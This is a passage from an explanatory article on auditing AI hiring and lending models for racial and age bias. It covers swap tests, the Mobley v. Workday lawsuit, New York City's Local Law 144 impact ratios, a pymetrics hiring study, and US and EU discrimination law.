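Adding "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question eliminated the approval gap and cut the interest rate gap from 0.35 to 0.14 points. An instruction to comply with fair lending laws removed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the rate gap. These results may not carry over to a real lender's prompt, since Karvonen and Marks found that similar instructions failed in realistic hiring prompts.

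### Newer lending audits

The models in this experiment are now several generations old, so its figures don't describe current models. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) also states the applicant's race and asks for an interest rate, but it reports both the size of the gap and what amounts to a causal discrimination score.

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) instead uses names in 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. It examines both a model's decisions and the mechanisms behind them. It randomly draws incomes from $40,000 to $150,000 and loan amounts from $200,000 to $1 million, so some applicants may request $1 million on an income of $40,000. A sound model would reject such an application under any name. Bowen and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from real applications.

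Vohra and Ravikiran's null result for consumer loans suggests that applicants' names have little effect on loan decisions in much newer models, but their audit didn't test models that were told the applicant's race.

### What an auditor needs in each case

Upstart's model would pass any test that changes only an applicant's race, because race is not an input. GPT-4 Turbo failed such a test, but only after researchers gave it information that a lender would normally leave out. Neither result alone shows how Black applicants would fare with a real lender.

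An outside auditor of a product like Upstart's can change a proxy for race, such as the applicant's college, and see whether the price changes. This requires a stable credit file, quotes requested within a few days of each other, and several colleges of each kind. The auditor needs the lender's records of real applicants and an estimate of their race to find out whether the model disadvantages Black applicants as a group. The auditor must also be able to retrain the model to find out whether the lender could avoid that disadvantage.

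With a language model, the auditor assigns the race or name, so they don't have to estimate anything. As in hiring, the harder part is obtaining the actual prompt and enough borderline applications. If the prompt includes a name and an address, the auditor should change them separately and together, in case the model infers race from the combination.

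## The Workday lawsuit and New York's audit law

A lender or employer whose model fails a swap test has not necessarily broken the law. In the United States, a plaintiff has to show that the result supports a claim of disparate treatment or disparate impact, which require different evidence. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) explains both claims in a lawsuit against Workday, a company whose software screens job applicants.

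For disparate treatment, a plaintiff must show that he belongs to a protected group, was qualified and was turned down. He must also show that similar people outside the group were treated better, or that something else about the rejection points to discrimination. He must show that the employer intended to discriminate, not just that it knew its policy would harm the group. A swap test is mainly relevant to the comparison with similar people, since the two versions of the applicant are as similar as the tester can make them.

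A plaintiff bringing a disparate impact claim doesn't have to prove intent. The plaintiff must identify a specific practice and show that it caused a significant disparity between groups. Under Title VII, the employer can then defend the practice as necessary for the business, and the plaintiff can reply that a less discriminatory alternative would have worked as well. Proving the disparity requires group selection rates, which a swap test doesn't measure.

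### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He graduated in 1995 from Morehouse, a historically Black college. He sued Workday in February 2023, alleging that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform since 2017, was qualified for them, and got none. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard that matched the contract work he was already doing there.

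Workday replied that it only supplies software. In the July 2024 order, Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could still be liable as an agent of the employers, because they had allegedly given it the job of rejecting applicants or moving them forward. She gave the example of a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and doesn't tell the employers who buy it. If vendors could not be liable as agents, seemingly nobody would be liable for that intentional discrimination.

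Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because he had alleged no facts suggesting that Workday intended to discriminate. Mobley may ask to restore them if discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, reveals intent. His disparate impact claims for race, age and disability survived. He needed only plausible allegations at that stage, and Lin found that the number and timing of his rejections, together with his claims about biased training data, met that standard.

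According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Lin gave preliminary approval in May 2025 for other applicants to join the age claim. In March 2026 she held that federal age discrimination law covers job applicants as well as employees, as HR Dive reported. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere had held that applicants cannot bring disparate impact claims under that law. In July she refused to let Workday appeal her March ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

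On June 22, 2026, Lin again refused to dismiss most of the case, without deciding whether the software discriminates. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, summarizes the order. The case now has four named plaintiffs, who can pursue claims under California law because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. One of them, Jill Hughes, can also argue that the software infers poor health from signs such as medical leave. Lin dismissed another plaintiff's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it.

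Judge Lin will next decide whether the applicants can sue as a group. On November 10, Workday opposed the proposed classes and asked her to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that for most of these people, there is no evidence that its AI scored them. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert had no data on age and declined to give an opinion on causation.

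Workday also points out, less persuasively, that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. Most job applications end in rejection or silence, so the useful comparison is how often each outcome occurred in each group. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

### What a swap test of the software could prove

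Workday said in a statement that its technology looks only at job qualifications, "not protected traits like race, age, or disability" (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). If so, a tester has no race field to change. The disparate impact claims could still succeed, because they concern the tools' effects.

A more useful test would change the details that might reveal a protected trait. Lin found it plausible that the tools could detect Mobley's race from Morehouse and his age from his graduation year. A tester could replace Morehouse with several similar colleges and see whether Mobley's score changes. The graduation year is harder to test. If the tester changes it from 1995 to 2015 but keeps his jobs from before 2015, the résumé describes an unusual career, and deleting those jobs would change his experience too.

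If replacing Morehouse raises the score, that would be good evidence that the college affected the result. Rerunning one of Mobley's real applications with the employer's original settings could show whether the college kept him out of the next round. A higher score wouldn't prove intent, since software can learn to mark down a college without anyone choosing that. It also wouldn't prove a disparity between Black and white applicants as groups, because few Black applicants attended Morehouse. The result might not apply to other employers, since each customer decides which features to turn on and how to configure them.

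The plaintiffs also have trouble getting evidence. In May 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that Workday could keep its bias-testing data secret, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege applied. Workday's public statements that it tests for bias didn't waive the privilege. The judge also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, which the plaintiffs would need to compare selection rates, even though some of the customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday.

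### Selection rates under Local Law 144

Under New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs in the city must have an independent auditor check the tool every year and must publish a summary of the results. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group by dividing the share of that group the tool selects by the share for the group with the highest selection rate. The auditor doesn't alter applications to test whether the tool's output changes.

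The law sets no minimum ratio, so "passing" usually means meeting the four-fifths rule, a federal guideline under which a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. The required audit doesn't cover age or disability, the grounds for two of Mobley's three original claims.

A tool can pass this audit and fail a swap test, or the reverse. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white applicants take a skills test. Tool A selects everyone with a high score, and Tool B also selects Black applicants with middling scores:

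| Score | Black applicants | White applicants | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30 | 60 | selects all | selects all |
| Middling | 30 | 20 | rejects all | selects Black applicants only |
| Low | 40 | 20 | rejects all | rejects all |

Tool A selects 30% of Black applicants and 60% of white ones, an impact ratio of 0.5, but changing an applicant's race never changes its decision. Tool B selects 60% of each group, a perfect ratio of 1. But changing an applicant's race reverses its decision for all 50 people with middling scores, so its causal discrimination score is 25%.

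Under US law, an employer could defend Tool A by showing that the skills test is necessary for the job. But Tool B would be illegal, because since 1991 Title VII has barred employers from adjusting employment test scores, or using different cutoffs, on the basis of race or sex.

### Gaps that an overall ratio hides

An impact ratio can also look good because it combines too many jobs. In Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, the researcher Sarah Bana imagines a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs. With 100 applicants from each group for each job, the figures might be:

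| Job | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Ratio, lower rate to higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 80% | 60% | 0.75 |
| Finance | 30% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Both together | 55% | 55% | 1.00 |

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found real cases of this kind among about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. All the applicants had played online games, made by the vendor pymetrics, that measure traits such as risk-taking and planning. For each position, a model compared an applicant's play with that of current employees and either recommended the applicant or didn't. Race was not an input, so a swap test on race would show no change in the model's recommendations.

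The researchers counted a position as having adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was too large to be chance. For selection rates s₁ and s₂ in groups of n₁ and n₂ applicants, with a combined rate of p, they calculated

z = (s₁ − s₂)/√(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

and required z to be at least 1.96. The finance job above has a z of 2.9, so it would count. With only 20 applicants in each group, the same rates would give 1.3 and it wouldn't. Because they tested hundreds of positions, they also applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms to 5%.

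| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended, all positions together | 52.5% | 53.3% |
| Ratio to the white rate of 58.3% | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with enough data to test | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |

The combined ratios are well above 0.8, but a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to positions with adverse impact against them. If the models for those positions had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most favoured group, another 11,513 of the 39,986 applications would have gone forward. The gap averages about 29 percentage points, so these aren't borderline cases, though some of it may be noise because the comparison is always with the highest of several rates.

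The finding is striking because pymetrics tries to remove group differences from each model before using it. One possible explanation is that the job applicants differed from the people on whom pymetrics had checked the model.

The study doesn't show that any employer broke the law. About 60% of applicants didn't report their race, and Bommasani and colleagues had no information on how well the recommended applicants would have done the job. They also couldn't tell whether a less discriminatory model was available. London was the most common city in the data, so US guidelines may not apply to many of the positions.

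They recommend that auditors report a ratio for each position, as US employment guidelines already call for from a single employer. Under New York's guidance, a vendor can supply records from many employers, and the official worked example appears to combine them all. They also cite research showing that many employers avoid the law by deciding it doesn't apply to them.

The study also bears on Mobley's case, partly because he alleges that Workday's tools incorporate pymetrics. Lin compared his rejections to one employer rejecting more than 100 qualified applicants like him. But Bommasani and colleagues found that one vendor's decisions about the same person are linked. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, more than independent decisions would produce. In Kline and colleagues' experiment with 108 large companies, by contrast, repeated rejections were about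 as common as expected by chance.

This supports Mobley's argument that a shared component caused his rejections. It also makes the rejections weaker evidence about race, because a model can reject the same person 100 times over something else in the application. The plaintiffs will need selection rates for many applicants to distinguish between these explanations.

### Credit models without race or sex

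The law largely determines how a lender's model will do on a swap test. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, bars lenders from considering race, sex, religion, national origin or marital status when they judge whether someone is creditworthy. With some exceptions, such as mortgages, it also bars them from asking about race or sex. A scoring model that follows the rule doesn't use either as an input, so it always passes a test that swaps them.

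Age is an exception, because a lender may use it in a statistically sound scoring system if it doesn't count against applicants aged 62 or over. A tester can check that condition directly by changing the age on an application.

### Disparate impact at the end of 2026

Because the models did not use race or sex, disparate impact was the main legal reason to examine their results. Regulation B referred to an "effects test", another name for disparate impact, until the new rule removed those references in July 2026. According to WBK's *CFPB Adopts Final Amendments to ECOA Regulations*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau argues that the Act lacks the wording that supports disparate impact claims under some other laws.

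According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, the agency has taken this position for the first time in nearly 50 years, and most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received opposed the rule. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* cautions that courts may not agree with the agency. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2024, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

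Disparate impact has a firmer basis in employment because Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. A 2025 executive order, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy", directed federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but a president can't repeal a statute. In practice, the order changes who brings the cases. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had backed Mobley, but applicants now have less reason to expect the agency's help.

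| Decision | Main federal law | Can an applicant sue over unequal effects alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Title VII and the age and disability laws | Yes, although courts disagree about age claims by applicants |
| Home loans | Fair Housing Act | Yes |
| Other loans | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Not under the current rule, which courts may reject |

Outside housing, federal credit law therefore now depends heavily on tests of differential treatment. These tests reveal little about a model that never receives the applicant's race, but they are still useful when a loan officer or a language model is given the applicant's name or address. If a test shows that a suspicious input, such as the applicant's college, changes the price of a loan, the plaintiff would still need evidence, such as internal emails, that the lender chose the input because of its link with race.

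### Direct and indirect discrimination in the EU

EU law makes a similar distinction. Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably, on grounds of race or ethnic origin, than another person in a comparable situation. The other person can be hypothetical, so the altered application in a swap test could serve as the comparison. The claimant doesn't have to prove intent, so a vendor whose model had learned by itself to penalize an applicant's ethnicity could be liable for direct discrimination. Mobley's similar claims, by contrast, failed for lack of intent.

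Indirect discrimination means using a neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The directive covers jobs and services offered to the public, including loans. A European borrower can therefore challenge a race-blind credit model over its effects if someone can measure them. That may be difficult because many European lenders hold no records of ethnicity.

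The EU's AI Act classes hiring systems as high-risk and adds duties for companies that make or use them. Bommasani and colleagues expected these duties to apply from August 2026, but an amendment has since postponed them to December 2, 2027.
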